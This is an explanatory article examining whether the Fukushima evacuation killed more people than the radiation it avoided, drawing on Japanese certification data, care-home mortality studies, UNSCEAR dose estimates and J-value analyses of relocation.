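# Fukushima evacuation deaths as evidence for the costs of precaution

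## What happened at Fukushima, and which deaths are counted?

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast and the cores of three reactors melted. More than 150,000 people in Fukushima Prefecture left their homes, some under government orders and others by choice. Over the following years, municipal committees in the prefecture certified 2,350 deaths as indirect results of the disaster. That is more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly, and far more than the government has attributed to radiation. Opponents of strict nuclear regulation, and more recently of strict AI regulation, cite these deaths as proof that precaution can kill more people than the danger it guards against. Much of that argument relies on the 2,350 figure, so it matters which deaths the committees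 counted.

### The accident and the evacuation

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. The disaster killed 19,782 people nationwide, including indirect deaths, according to the Reconstruction Agency (2026), the government body in charge of rebuilding the region.

The plant's running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and the tsunami had flooded the equipment that should have cooled it. According to the chronicle in Fukushima Medical University's *FUKUSHIMA いのちの最前線*, the government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03 and at 21:23 ordered everyone within 3 km of the plant to leave. At 05:44 the next morning, with radiation rising in the control room of Unit 1, it widened the order to 10 km. A hydrogen explosion hit Unit 1 that afternoon, and by evening, about 21 hours after the 3 km order, the government had extended the radius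 to 20 km.

More explosions followed on 14 and 15 March. At 11:00 on 15 March the government told people living between 20 and 30 km from the plant to stay indoors, and ten days later it advised them to leave voluntarily.

A good part of the Fukushima evacuation happened in places where nobody had ordered one. Minamisoma, a city of 71,494 people, has its southern edge 11 km from the plant. Only one of its districts, Odaka, with 12,834 residents, was largely inside the 20 km evacuation zone. Yet by about 26 March the population of the whole city had fallen to some 10,000, according to *南相馬市における震災関連死の原因と対応策* (2012), the city's own account of its indirect deaths. Hospital and care home staff left with their families, and the institutions could no longer run, so the patients had to leave too, some of them in trucks and helicopters. City buses took out another 4,806 people.

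In April the government redrew the evacuation zones using expected radiation dose as well as distance from the plant. It closed the 20 km zone, told people in much of the surrounding ring to be ready to leave, and ordered residents out of places farther away where it expected them to receive more than 20 millisieverts in a year, including the village of Iitate. According to Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026), the number of displaced people peaked at 164,865 in May 2012, and 22,625 were still away in May 2026. Yasumura's *Evacuation Effect on Excess Mortality Among Institutionalized Elderly After the Fukushima Daiichi* (2014) gives nearly the same total for May 2012, which includes people who left voluntarily.

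### Dose, risk and precaution

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose used to estimate health risk. Natural background radiation gives a person roughly 2 to 3 mSv a year, so the April threshold was about seven to ten times that.

Radiation authorities generally estimate risk from a dose using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless. The International Commission on Radiological Protection assumes roughly a 5% added risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv, so 20 mSv adds a risk of about one in a thousand. Below about 100 mSv, epidemiologists struggle to distinguish any extra cancers from the ordinary rate, so the model's estimates at the doses in question here are extrapolations. If 100,000 people each received 20 mSv, the model would predict about 100 eventual deaths, while a model with a threshold above 20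 mSv would predict none.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. The weak form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. The term "cost-effective" leaves room to consider how the measures themselves affect people, so a government that evacuates a town under the weak form still has to weigh the deaths it expects among the evacuees. The strong form reverses the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to accept the risk must first show that it is safe, and until then protection comes first, whatever its consequences. Under this form, a government that looks only at the radiation does not have to weigh the evacuation deaths.

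### How a death becomes "disaster-related"

In the official statistics, a disaster-related death is a legal finding. A family applies to its municipality for condolence money, and a committee of doctors, lawyers and officials reviews the papers. The death is counted if the committee accepts that the disaster indirectly caused it. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) reports that the payment is 5 million yen if the person who died was the main breadwinner and 2.5 million yen if not.

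*Disaster-related deaths* (Yamamura, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces the category to relief payments after heavy rains in August 1967, though most other accounts start with the Kobe earthquake of 1995. It was not designed as a health statistic, and Japan had no common national definition until April 2019, eight years after Fukushima. That definition, given in the Cabinet Office's casebook for municipalities (*災害関連死事例集*), covers deaths from injuries that the disaster made worse, or from illness due to the physical strain of evacuation life. A municipality must also have recognised the death as caused by the disaster under the 1973 condolence law. This makes the definition circular for anyone using the numbers, because a death counts if a municipality has decided that it counts.

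Municipalities decide which deaths count as disaster-related by a legal test of adequate causation, with no uniform medical standard. In *災害関連死について*, Miyamoto draws on experience on Iwate Prefecture's review board and calls this the hardest part of the work. The central government has deliberately not set a uniform standard. A Cabinet Office official told Jiji Press that fixed standards could "impede flexible judgment on the front lines."

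*Necessity of long-term support after disasters* (Yamamoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of criteria that committees have used to decide whether a death was related to a disaster. The Nagaoka criteria date from a 2004 earthquake in Niigata Prefecture. A committee using them presumes that a death more than six months after the disaster is unrelated to it, and gives no explicit weight to what happened to the person after the earthquake. Minamisoma found this unworkable for people who were still displaced long after six months, so it wrote its own criteria, which have no time limit. Its committee asks whether an illness, even a common one such as pneumonia or heart failure, would have run the same course without the disaster, and may certify the death if the disaster "even slightly hastened" it.

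The choice of rule greatly affects the count. Of the disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma, 41.0% came within three months of the disaster, 21.2% between three and six months, and 37.8% later, according to Yamamura and colleagues. A committee that applied the Nagaoka presumption strictly would have rejected that last group. The broader rule makes the total harder to use in calculations, because a death that came a week early and one that came ten years early each add one to the count.

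### The official totals

The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026) gives the latest count of disaster-related deaths, through the end of 2025. The table shows this count alongside the police count of direct deaths from Jiji Press' *2,519 Still Unaccounted for 15 Yrs after Huge Quake, Tsunami* (2026).

| Prefecture | Disaster-related deaths | Of these, within six months | Direct deaths | Missing |
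|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 2,350 | 1,043 | 1,614 | 196 |
| Miyagi | 932 | 877 | 9,545 | 1,213 |
| Iwate | 472 | 401 | 4,675 | 1,106 |

Fukushima had about a sixth of Miyagi's direct deaths but two and a half times its disaster-related deaths. The nuclear accident is the obvious explanation, and the geography supports it. Minamisoma, Tomioka and Namie, all near the plant, account for 1,423 of Fukushima's 2,350 disaster-related deaths. Tanaka (2015), in *Prolonged Living as a Refugee from the Area Around a Stricken Nuclear*, compared rates per 1,000 residents and found that disaster-related deaths outnumbered the dead and missing in exactly the areas under evacuation orders.

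The counts for Fukushima and Miyagi are not far apart for the first six months. Nearly all of the gap comes from later deaths, with 1,307 in Fukushima and 55 in Miyagi. Part of this gap must reflect a real difference in deaths, since people from the towns around the plant could not go home for years and most people in Miyagi faced nothing like it. Part may also reflect a difference in how deaths were counted. To the extent that committees in Miyagi and Iwate followed the six-month presumption, or families there assumed that a late application was hopeless, late deaths in those prefectures would have gone uncounted. The published totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

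Most of the dead in Fukushima were old, with 2,112 of the 2,350 over 65. *Categorization of disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma city after the Fukushima nuclear disaster* (Yoshimura, Sawano and colleagues, 2024) reports an average age at death of 82.7, based on the files on 520 certified deaths in the city. A fair number of people that age die in any given year even without a disaster, and a committee reviewing individual files cannot be sure which of them would have died anyway.

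### Why the total is not a count of people killed by evacuation

Disaster-related deaths are a broader category than evacuation-related deaths, which are deaths brought forward by moving people or by their displacement. Minamisoma City's *南相馬市東日本大震災における災害関連死認定基準* treats the earthquake and the nuclear accident as a single disaster, and it accepts deaths due to failing hospitals and care homes, cut utilities, blocked transport and stress, as well as life in evacuation. Of the 520 deaths that Yoshimura and colleagues studied, only 27 (5%) were of people who never evacuated. The other 95% did evacuate, but this does not establish that evacuation caused their deaths.

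The best evidence on causes is the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死に関する報告(案)* (2012). Officials reviewed death certificates and committee papers for 734 deaths in Fukushima and 529 in Iwate and Miyagi, and marked every cause that seemed to apply, so one death could have several. In Fukushima they marked exhaustion from life in shelters and similar places in 433 cases, exhaustion from the journey there in 380, existing illness that worsened because a hospital stopped working in 186, and delayed first treatment for the same reason in 51. They marked stress from the earthquake and tsunami in 38 cases and stress from the nuclear accident in 33.

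Iwate and Miyagi serve as a rough control group because they had the earthquake and tsunami but no comparable nuclear evacuation. Officials there marked the journey as a cause in 21 of 529 deaths (4%), against 52% in Fukushima, and it is hard to explain that gap without the evacuation. The gap for shelter life was much smaller (39% against 59%), since the tsunami also filled shelters. Hospitals in Fukushima lost power and water, like those elsewhere on the coast, but they also lost staff who fled the radiation. The tally counts both problems as hospital failure, so it doesn't show how many of those deaths were due to the evacuation.

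The case notes attached to the review, which come from the whole region, describe disaster-related deaths in varied circumstances. A bedridden patient with a feeding tube spent eight hours on an evacuation bus, a care-home resident could not get dialysis because the power was out, and another person fell ill after the tsunami swept them up. Only the first death is clearly related to the evacuation.

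World Nuclear News' *The health effects of Fukushima*, a 2012 trade report, misread the same review in the opposite direction. It attributed just 34 early deaths to the forced move from people's homes. In the agency's table, 34 is the three-prefecture figure for deaths linked to stress from the nuclear accident. The table lists deaths linked to the move itself in a separate column, where the figure is 401.

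Yasumura suggests that most of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths came from the government-ordered evacuation. The 2012 review is reasonably consistent with evacuation as the main cause, at least for the early deaths, but it covers less than a third of the eventual total. The claim that the government ordered the evacuation is harder to defend, because many people left parts of Minamisoma outside the 20 km zone.

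The total also leaves people out. Officials look into a death only if a relative applies, so an old person who lived alone and had no surviving family is likely to go uncounted, as Yamamura and colleagues point out. Relatives may give up when they learn that they must assemble medical certificates tracing the whole decline, and for deaths that came years later, the hospital may no longer have the records.

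Indirect deaths can also be estimated without relying on families or committees, by comparing all deaths with the number expected without the disaster. Zheng, Feng and Ishiwatari (2022) tried this for 131 municipalities in Fukushima, Miyagi and Iwate in *Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System of The Great East Japan Earthquake*. They fitted a trend to each municipality's yearly deaths in 2000–2010 and 2018–2019 and used it to estimate expected deaths in 2011–2017. Subtracting the expected deaths and the direct deaths from the actual total left 4,657 indirect deaths, compared with 3,784 recorded.

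That looks like a straightforward undercount, but the breakdown by prefecture is odd. The model gives 1,734 indirect deaths in Miyagi, where committees had certified 925, and 1,350 in Iwate, where they had certified 467. For Fukushima it gives 1,573 against 2,229, which would mean that Fukushima's committees certified 656 deaths too many. (The three recorded figures add up to 3,621. The 3,784 appears to be the total for all ten prefectures with such deaths.)

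It would be unwise to rely on any of this. A cruder version of the calculation in the same paper gives 6,988. Zheng and colleagues concede that the model needs refining and that a fuller method would account for migration, which is a serious gap because tens of thousands of people had left the prefecture. Even a perfect estimate of excess deaths would combine the effects of the evacuation with those of everything else that went wrong over seven years.

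The subtraction also seems to contain a mistake. The cruder calculation removes 19,759 "direct" deaths, but the Reconstruction Agency's *「東日本大震災からの復興の状況に関する報告」の正誤について* (2025) describes that figure as including disaster-related deaths. The main model probably has the same problem. Its estimate for Miyagi is 12,295 excess deaths, of which 1,734 are indirect, so it must have removed 10,561. That almost matches the Reconstruction Agency's combined toll of 10,570 for the prefecture and is about a thousand more than the police count of direct deaths. Subtracting disaster-related deaths makes the estimate of indirect deaths too low. In Miyagi, this error is roughly offset because the police count leaves out people who are still missing. In Fukushima, which has 196 missing and more than 2,000 disaster-related deaths, the missing would offset little of the error. If the model treated Fukushima the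 same way, correcting it would add around 2,000 deaths to the estimate, and the prefecture's apparent overcount would become an undercount.

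## Did the evacuation kill more people than the radiation would have?

The evacuation almost certainly killed more frail residents of some care homes near the plant than the radiation would have. For evacuees as a whole, the answer depends on how much radiation they would have received if they had stayed, and on whether one counts deaths or years of life lost.

*Health effects of radiation and other health problems in the aftermath of nuclear accidents* (Hasegawa, Tanigawa and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2015) reviews early research on the dangers of both the radiation and the evacuation. About 2,200 hospital patients and care-home residents were evacuated in a hurry before 14 March, and more than 50 of them died on the way or soon afterwards, from causes such as hypothermia, dehydration and existing illnesses. Among elderly evacuees who needed nursing care, mortality roughly tripled for three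 months and then stayed at about one and a half times its original level. The review does not give a total for deaths from the evacuation or compare them with deaths from radiation, so that comparison needs another source.

### Deaths among patients and care-home residents

The hospital deaths are the easiest to link to the evacuation, because many came within hours or days of the move. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, report that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more within three months. Many of these patients are probably among the 50 or so in the Lancet review.

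Later deaths are harder to interpret. Igarashi, Tagami and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals*, followed 97 patients who reached a large hospital about 100 km west of the plant in the second half of March. Nobody died during that transfer, but 41 of the 86 patients the researchers could trace had died by the end of the year. Their median age was 86 and most could not eat by mouth, so many would have died that year anyway. The researchers compared them only with evacuated care-home residents, who were less ill, so the study can't show how many patients would have survived if they had stayed in their own hospitals.

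*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) had a better baseline. It compared death rates before and after the earthquake, using records on 715 people who had lived in five Minamisoma care homes during the five years before it. Of the 328 residents who were there on 11 March, 75 died during a follow-up of roughly six to eleven months. The death rate rose from 14.9 to 39.8 per 100 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The relative mortality was 2.68, with a 95% interval of 2.04 to 3.49.

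The change in death rate varied widely among the five homes, from no increase (a ratio of 0.98) to nearly four times the earlier rate (3.93). Distance made no measurable difference, but the first move was about twice as deadly as later ones. The home with no increase had its own medical service, kept its kitchen running, and moved its residents once, with government help. Three others moved without help to places that were not ready for them, where residents slept on thin floor mattresses and medical supplies stopped for three days. The home with the worst record also had government help and suitable vehicles, but its residents were sicker to begin with. Five homes are too few to separate the effects of planning from those of the residents' health, so it is unclear whether good organisation would have prevented most of the deaths.

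All five nursing homes were in the stay-indoors ring outside the compulsory 20 km evacuation zone. The managers evacuated all five because they feared the radiation and were running short of food, fuel and medicine. Nomura and colleagues therefore could not compare the evacuees with residents who stayed, so the increase in mortality includes the effects of the earthquake, the cold and the shortages as well as the move.

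The same group later compared 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities by whether they evacuated at the time of the disaster. Those who did had 3.37 times the mortality of those who did not (95% interval 1.66 to 6.81), according to *Public health after a nuclear disaster*, a 2016 article in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*. This makes it hard to attribute the deaths to the earthquake alone. The comparison is still imperfect, because the homes that stayed open were presumably the ones that still had enough staff and supplies.

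### Comparing the evacuation with the radiation

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) measures harm by loss of life expectancy, the average time by which a hazard shortens life. A simple count of deaths would treat a cancer that kills someone at 60 as equal to a pneumonia that kills a 90-year-old a few months early, which this measure avoids. The losses are totalled in person-days, so 100 people who each lose one day together lose 100 person-days.

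The study covered 191 residents and 184 staff at three of Nomura's five homes in Minamisoma. It compared the residents with 198 others at two homes in the city of Soma, who went through the same earthquake but did not evacuate. After adjustment for age, sex and level of care, a straight line was fitted to the share of residents still alive on each day. In Minamisoma the line fell by 0.00238 a day during the first 90 days, so about 21% of the residents died. In Soma it fell by 0.000881 a day, or about 8%. Before the disaster, both groups had lost around 3% in a typical 90 days. The difference between 21% and 8% amounts to roughly 25 deaths among the 191 Minamisoma residents.

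To convert deaths into lost time, Murakami and colleagues measured the area between the survival lines before and after the disaster. The result depends heavily on what happens after day 90. The published slopes reproduce the paper's results if nobody else dies after day 90 until the pre-disaster line has fallen to the same level, about two years after the disaster. This amounts to assuming that the evacuation killed the residents who had the least time left, so each extra death accounts for only about one year of lost life. If the people who died had been typical residents, the loss would be several times larger. The researchers chose a method that would not overstate the harm of evacuating.

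The total loss was 11,000 person-days, or about 58 days per resident. Applying the Soma death rates to the same residents gives 880 person-days, an estimate of what they would have lost in the disaster without an evacuation. The difference, about 10,000 person-days, is the estimated loss from the evacuation.

Murakami and colleagues estimated that if residents and staff had left 90 days later, on 20 June instead of 22 March, residents would have received a radiation dose of only 0.40 mSv and staff, who spent more time outdoors, 0.58 mSv. They also calculated what would have happened if everyone had stayed and received 20 or 100 mSv in the first year, the lowest and highest reference levels that the International Commission on Radiological Protection sets for emergencies. They converted dose into cancer deaths using data on atomic bomb survivors.

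| Life lost, in person-days | 191 residents | 184 staff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after the rapid evacuation | 11,000 | not measured | – |
| Radiation from staying 90 more days | 1.7 | 26 | 27 |
| Radiation at 20 mSv | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Radiation at 100 mSv | 530 | 5,300 | 5,800 |

The abstract compares 11,000 person-days of life lost after the evacuation with 27 from radiation, but the first figure covers only residents and the second also includes staff. For residents alone, the radiation figure is 1.7 person-days, or about 13 minutes each. Even at 100 mSv, a dose far higher than any at these homes, residents would have lost about a twentieth as much life as they did after the evacuation.

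One reason to be careful with this result is the choice of homes. Murakami and colleagues left out one home because it was a different type of facility and another because, by their account, it lay outside the zone where the government had told people to stay indoors. Those are reasonable grounds, but the excluded homes had the smallest increases in mortality. During Nomura's follow-up, 15 of their 137 residents died, compared with 60 of the 191 in the other three homes. Including them would considerably reduce the average loss per resident, though that loss would still be far larger than the loss from radiation.

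The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many residents would have died if they had stayed. The paper's results list the evacuation risk for a June departure as "Unknown". An orderly move three months later might still have killed some residents, and others might have died while waiting in a city that was short of medicine and staff. The 27 person-days cover only the radiation. A delay would have saved about 10,000 person-days only if the Minamisoma homes could have kept operating as well as those in Soma, but the Minamisoma homes were already running out of supplies when they evacuated.

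The usual alternative to evacuation is sheltering in place, which means staying indoors with supplies and care. One speaker whose work Matsumoto and colleagues summarise modelled a release like the one from Fukushima's Unit 2 and found that two days indoors cut the first week's dose by about 60%. Keeping institutions running was harder, because hospitals under the stay-indoors order ran out of staff and supplies. The care homes therefore provide strong evidence that sudden, badly supported moves are dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how many people a stay-indoors order would have saved without extra nurses, fuel and medicine.

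### How many people has the radiation killed?

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) assessed data up to the end of 2019 in *Levels and effects of radiation exposure*. It found no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents directly attributable to radiation, and no radiation deaths among the emergency workers.

By the end of 2018 the Japanese government had nevertheless compensated six people who had worked at the plant after the accident, three with leukaemia, two with thyroid cancer and one with lung cancer. The lung cancer case is usually cited as the accident's only official radiation death. UNSCEAR points out that these awards do not prove that radiation caused the cancers. Under the compensation rules, a solid cancer may qualify if the worker received at least 100 mSv, the diagnosis came at least five years after first exposure, and there was no other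 apparent cause. People often compare the single lung cancer death with the 2,350 disaster-related deaths, but both figures come from compensation schemes rather than medical counts.

The true number of radiation deaths may be higher than one, because a few extra cancers would be undetectable among the ordinary ones. UNSCEAR infers two or three extra cancers among the 174 workers who received 100 mSv or more, on top of about 70 that would occur anyway. It also infers 10 to 50 extra lifetime cases of leukaemia among people in Fukushima Prefecture who were in the womb or no older than five at the time of the accident, compared with about 640 expected without it. Not all of these cancers will be fatal.

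Thyroid cancer is more disputed. The prefecture screened about 300,000 young people in the first round and found 116 confirmed or suspected cancers, many more than normal. UNSCEAR attributes the excess mainly to the screening, because sensitive ultrasound finds small tumours that would never have caused symptoms. It also notes that almost no cases occurred among those under five at the time of the accident, the group with the sharpest rise after Chernobyl. Kataoka objects, in a critique from the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center titled *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, that the thyroid estimates rely on measurements of 1,080 people from outside the 30 km zone. The objection has some merit, since Hasegawa and colleagues also report that direct measurements were possible for only a small number of evacuees, and one of the surveys they cite covered just 62. Still, the age pattern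 is hard to reconcile with a large radiation effect.

Applying the linear no-threshold model to the whole of Japan gives a much higher death toll. The accident added about 14,000 person-sieverts (the average dose multiplied by the number of people) in its first year, roughly a twentieth of the 280,000 that UNSCEAR estimates the country receives annually from natural background radiation. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that first-year dose would eventually cause about 700 deaths. Lifetime doses are up to four times as high, so the total could reach 2,800. UNSCEAR advises against this kind of calculation because it multiplies very small doses, well within the normal variation in background radiation, by a very large population. That may not convince someone who takes the linear model literally. But the calculation is of little use for judging the evacuation, since most people in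 Japan never lived near the plant and evacuating the area around it did little to change their dose.

### What the evacuation prevented

Radiation has harmed so few evacuees partly because they left. A 2021 Reuters report, *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say*, notes that evacuations and other measures significantly reduced exposure. Comparing evacuation deaths with the radiation deaths that occurred afterwards therefore makes the evacuation look worse than it was. If an evacuation worked perfectly, no one who left would die from radiation, however dangerous the area had been.

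The better comparison uses the averted dose, which is the radiation people would have received by staying minus what they received after leaving. UNSCEAR estimates that the average first-year dose to adults in each evacuated group ranged from less than 0.05 to about 6 mSv, and that evacuating averted up to about 40 mSv.

For a rough upper estimate, suppose that all 165,000 people displaced at the peak would otherwise have received an extra 40 mSv. At the same risk of 5% per sievert, the evacuation would have prevented about 330 fatal cancers. Not all of Fukushima's 2,350 disaster-related deaths were due to the evacuation, but even if only a fifth were, it would have killed more people than it saved.

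Counting years of life makes the result much closer. Murakami and colleagues estimate that a 40-year-old loses about four days of life expectancy at 20 mSv, which implies about eight days at 40 mSv. For 165,000 people, that is about 3,600 years. If each of the 2,350 disaster-related deaths shortened a life by one year, as the care-home calculation assumes, 2,350 years were lost, and the evacuation saved more life than it took. However, 40 mSv was the top of the range. With an average averted dose of 10 mSv, the evacuation saved only about 900 years. One year per death is also a low estimate, especially for people who were living at home before the disaster. On the other hand, people who stayed for many years would have kept receiving radiation. The evacuation probably took more years of life than it saved, but this is much less certain than for the three care homes, where more years would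 have been lost than saved even at 40 mSv.

These figures leave out harm that has not killed anyone yet, though some of it may shorten lives later. Hasegawa and colleagues cite surveys in which 14.6% of adults from the evacuation zones had signs of serious psychological distress in 2011, compared with about 3% elsewhere in Japan, although few people responded. Diabetes among evacuees rose from 10.2% to 12.2%, with no such increase among residents who stayed.

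The balance is also very different for the young. A dose of 100 mSv shortens life expectancy by an average of 49 days for a woman of 20, but by 1.4 days for a woman of 80, who is likely to die of something else before a cancer can develop. Infants had the most to gain from leaving, since radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid and young children are especially sensitive to it. UNSCEAR estimates that the evacuation averted thyroid doses of up to about 500 milligrays (a measure of absorbed radiation energy) in infants. Preschool children in the contaminated areas around Chernobyl received 449 milligrays on average, according to figures in Hasegawa's review, and thyroid cancer among children living near that plant increased markedly. Most patients survive thyroid cancer, so a comparison based on deaths includes little of the benefit of preventing it.

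A result from people in their eighties who needed constant care therefore shouldn't be applied to families with small children. Care homes can't run without staff, so the young couldn't all have been moved while the frail stayed. Radiation during a 90-day delay would have caused a loss of 27 person-days, 26 of them among the staff, about a quarter of whom were under 30. Keeping the residents where they were would have meant asking those workers to accept a small cancer risk for the residents' sake.

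## Was the evacuation excessive given what was known in March 2011?

Scientists needed months or years to work out how much radiation people near the plant would have received. The officials who ordered the evacuation did not have those figures and did not know how much more radiation the reactors would release.

A decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Judging it by the information available at the time means considering every outcome that seemed possible, weighted by how likely it seemed. Suppose a much larger release would have given 500 mSv to each of the 78,000 people inside the 20 km zone. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv, about 1,950 of them would eventually have died. If officials had expected the evacuation to kill 200 people, it would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of that release was above about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they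 show how a release that probably won't happen can justify an evacuation.

Under this standard, officials can still be at fault for ignoring information they had or for failing to prepare for a danger they could have foreseen. The date of each decision also matters, because the government knew far more when it made the later decisions about long-term displacement and closing Japan's reactors than when it ordered the emergency evacuation. Critics often treat all three as a single act of precaution.

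### The emergency evacuation

The prime minister's office chose the evacuation zones knowing little about what was happening inside the reactors. Tetsuro Fukuyama, the deputy chief cabinet secretary in charge of the evacuation, later testified that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had not kept the office informed, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Lack of information hampered government's evacuation efforts in Fukushima crisis*. Officials widened the zone in steps because they feared people farther out would block the roads for those closest to the plant. They told residents between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors because moving all 140,000 people within 30 km could have taken four or five days.

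The automatic systems had also failed. *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the government inquiry's final report from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, explains that plant data should have fed SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where fallout will go. A relay device at the plant lost power because TEPCO had never connected it to its backup battery. Workers had tried to connect it in November 2010, but the cable was too short. The battery might have lasted only two hours anyway, and the government's data line failed the same afternoon as the relay.

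Without plant data, SPEEDI's operators assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, which let them forecast the direction of the fallout but not the dose. None of the agencies that received these forecasts used them to plan the evacuation, although the inquiry concluded that they would have helped decide which way to send people. Uncertainty about the reactors does not easily excuse that failure.

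On 15 March Koichiro Genba, the minister for national policy, asked the Japan Atomic Energy Commission to plan for losing control of every reactor at the plant. Yamashita's *Government considered evacuating 500,000 after nuclear accident* reports that officials drew up a plan to move everyone within 50 km, but that the government kept the 20 km zone after consulting experts.

The commission's chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, completed a worst-case scenario for Prime Minister Naoto Kan on 25 March. According to the Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke reports worst scenario* (2012), it assumed that another hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 would drive all the workers away, leaving nobody to restore cooling to the three damaged reactors, and that the spent fuel in Unit 4's storage pool would melt through the concrete. Applying the contamination thresholds from Chernobyl, Kondo found that compulsory relocation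 could reach 170 km from the plant, and that the government might have to help people who chose to leave areas up to 250 km away, including central Tokyo. About 50 million people lived within 250 km of the plant, according to BMK, Austria's climate ministry.

Kondo's scenario is weak evidence in defence of the evacuation, though it is often cited. He finished it nearly two weeks after the 20 km order, assumed a steady wind and ignored the local geography. In The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), Kondo calls it "total fiction", written to work out how to stop the crisis from escalating.

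Advice from outside Japan is a better guide to what seemed prudent. Jolly, Tabuchi and Bradsher (2011) reported in the *New York Times* on 25 March that the United States was telling its citizens to stay at least 50 miles (80 km) away, and that the plant looked too badly damaged to bring under control soon. The International Atomic Energy Agency found radiation above its evacuation criteria in a village about 40 km to the northwest and advised Japan to reassess. RTTNews' *Japan not to widen nuclear evacuation zone* reported that the government saw no immediate need to act. The government was arguably too slow to evacuate areas to the northwest. On 15 March a monitoring car in the town of Namie had measured 330 microsieverts an hour. At that rate, a person outdoors would receive 20 mSv in two and a half days.

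The evacuation order looks reasonable for healthy people within 20 km. One reactor building had already exploded, other reactors were in trouble, and most families could leave at fairly low risk to their health.

The case for moving frail patients was much weaker, even with the information available at the time. By the figures from the Minamisoma care homes, radiation would have shortened residents' lives as much as the evacuation did only at a dose of around 2,000 mSv, assuming cancer risk kept rising in proportion to dose. So even officials and managers who feared a far larger release had good reason to keep such residents in place while staff and supplies lasted. Murakami and colleagues point out that experts had known since Chernobyl that evacuation has health risks, although nobody had quantitatively compared them with the risks of radiation.

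Yasuda (2023), in *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*, concludes that moving patients who needed continuous care was not justified, because the deaths during and soon after the move far outweighed the averted cancer risk of at most about 1 in 364. That argument relies on doses nobody knew in March 2011. It also offers little guidance on what the hospitals should have done once their staff had left.

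The more serious failure was in the planning before the accident. Japan's emergency plans covered only the area within 8 to 10 km of a plant, according to *Evacuation after a nuclear accident*, a review of the three largest reactor accidents. Planners could have arranged ambulances, nurses and spare beds for the hospitals farther out without predicting the state of the reactors.

### The years of displacement

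The government declared the reactors stable in December 2011. By then surveys had mapped the contamination, so uncertainty about doses does not explain why so many people stayed away after that.

According to Murakami (2016), in *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science*, the authorities could lift an evacuation order only once the added dose was below 20 mSv a year, services and decontamination were far enough along, and they had discussed it sufficiently with residents. The dose limit goes back to a report in which the British Royal Society judged that a yearly risk of death of one in a thousand "may not be totally unacceptable" if the people exposed know about the risk, gain something from accepting it, and have had everything reasonable done to reduce it. An elderly person who wanted to go home could arguably meet those conditions.

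In practice, a much stricter standard came to be used for return. In April 2011 Toshiso Kosako, a radiation expert advising the Cabinet, resigned in protest at the use of 20 mSv a year as the limit for schoolyards, arguing that very few nuclear workers ever received that much. In August the government adopted a long-term goal of 1 mSv a year. Sekiya (2026), in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, describes Kosako's protest as one cause of the change.

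Officials converted this goal of 1 mSv a year into an hourly meter reading. They assumed that a person spends 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden house, which blocks about 60% of the radiation. A year is then equivalent to 365 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) = 5,256 hours outdoors, and 1 mSv over that time is 0.19 microsieverts an hour. Adding 0.04 for natural background gives 0.23 microsieverts an hour. This became the rough standard for decontamination, and many people came to regard anywhere above it as unsafe. When the village of Kawauchi reopened part of its evacuation zone in October 2014, the added dose there was only 1 to 2 mSv a year.

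The obvious alternative was to lift the orders sooner, at a dose closer to the official 20 mSv, and to keep supporting families who preferred to stay away. This would have let people choose whether to return. More than half of Fukushima's certified deaths came after the first six months, when many displaced people still did not have that choice. Earlier reopening would not have brought everyone home, however. In a September 2011 survey that Murakami cites, 70% of residents in Fukushima and the two prefectures to its north did not trust government institutions.

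The best-known attempt to weigh the costs of relocation uses the J-value (J for judgement), which the engineer Philip Thomas and colleagues developed. J is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that would be reasonable to pay for the life expectancy gained, so a value above 1 means overspending. The maximum comes from an index of life quality, which in its simplest form is Q = G^q × X, where G is income per person, X is remaining life expectancy, and q expresses how much people value income relative to longer life. A safety measure lowers G and raises X, and the most it should cost is the amount that leaves Q unchanged. For small changes, that amount, as a percentage of income, is the percentage gain in life expectancy divided by q. If q were 0.2, for example, a 1% gain in life expectancy would be worth up to 5% of income.

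*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017) applies the J-value method to long-term moves and finds no support for relocating the 160,000 people displaced after Fukushima. For Chernobyl, it supports relocating between 26% and 62% of the roughly 115,000 people moved in 1986, and none of the 220,000 moved after 1990. One of the researchers, writing on the University of Bristol's PolicyBristol blog (2017), estimates that the Fukushima evacuation added an average of less than three months to life expectancy.

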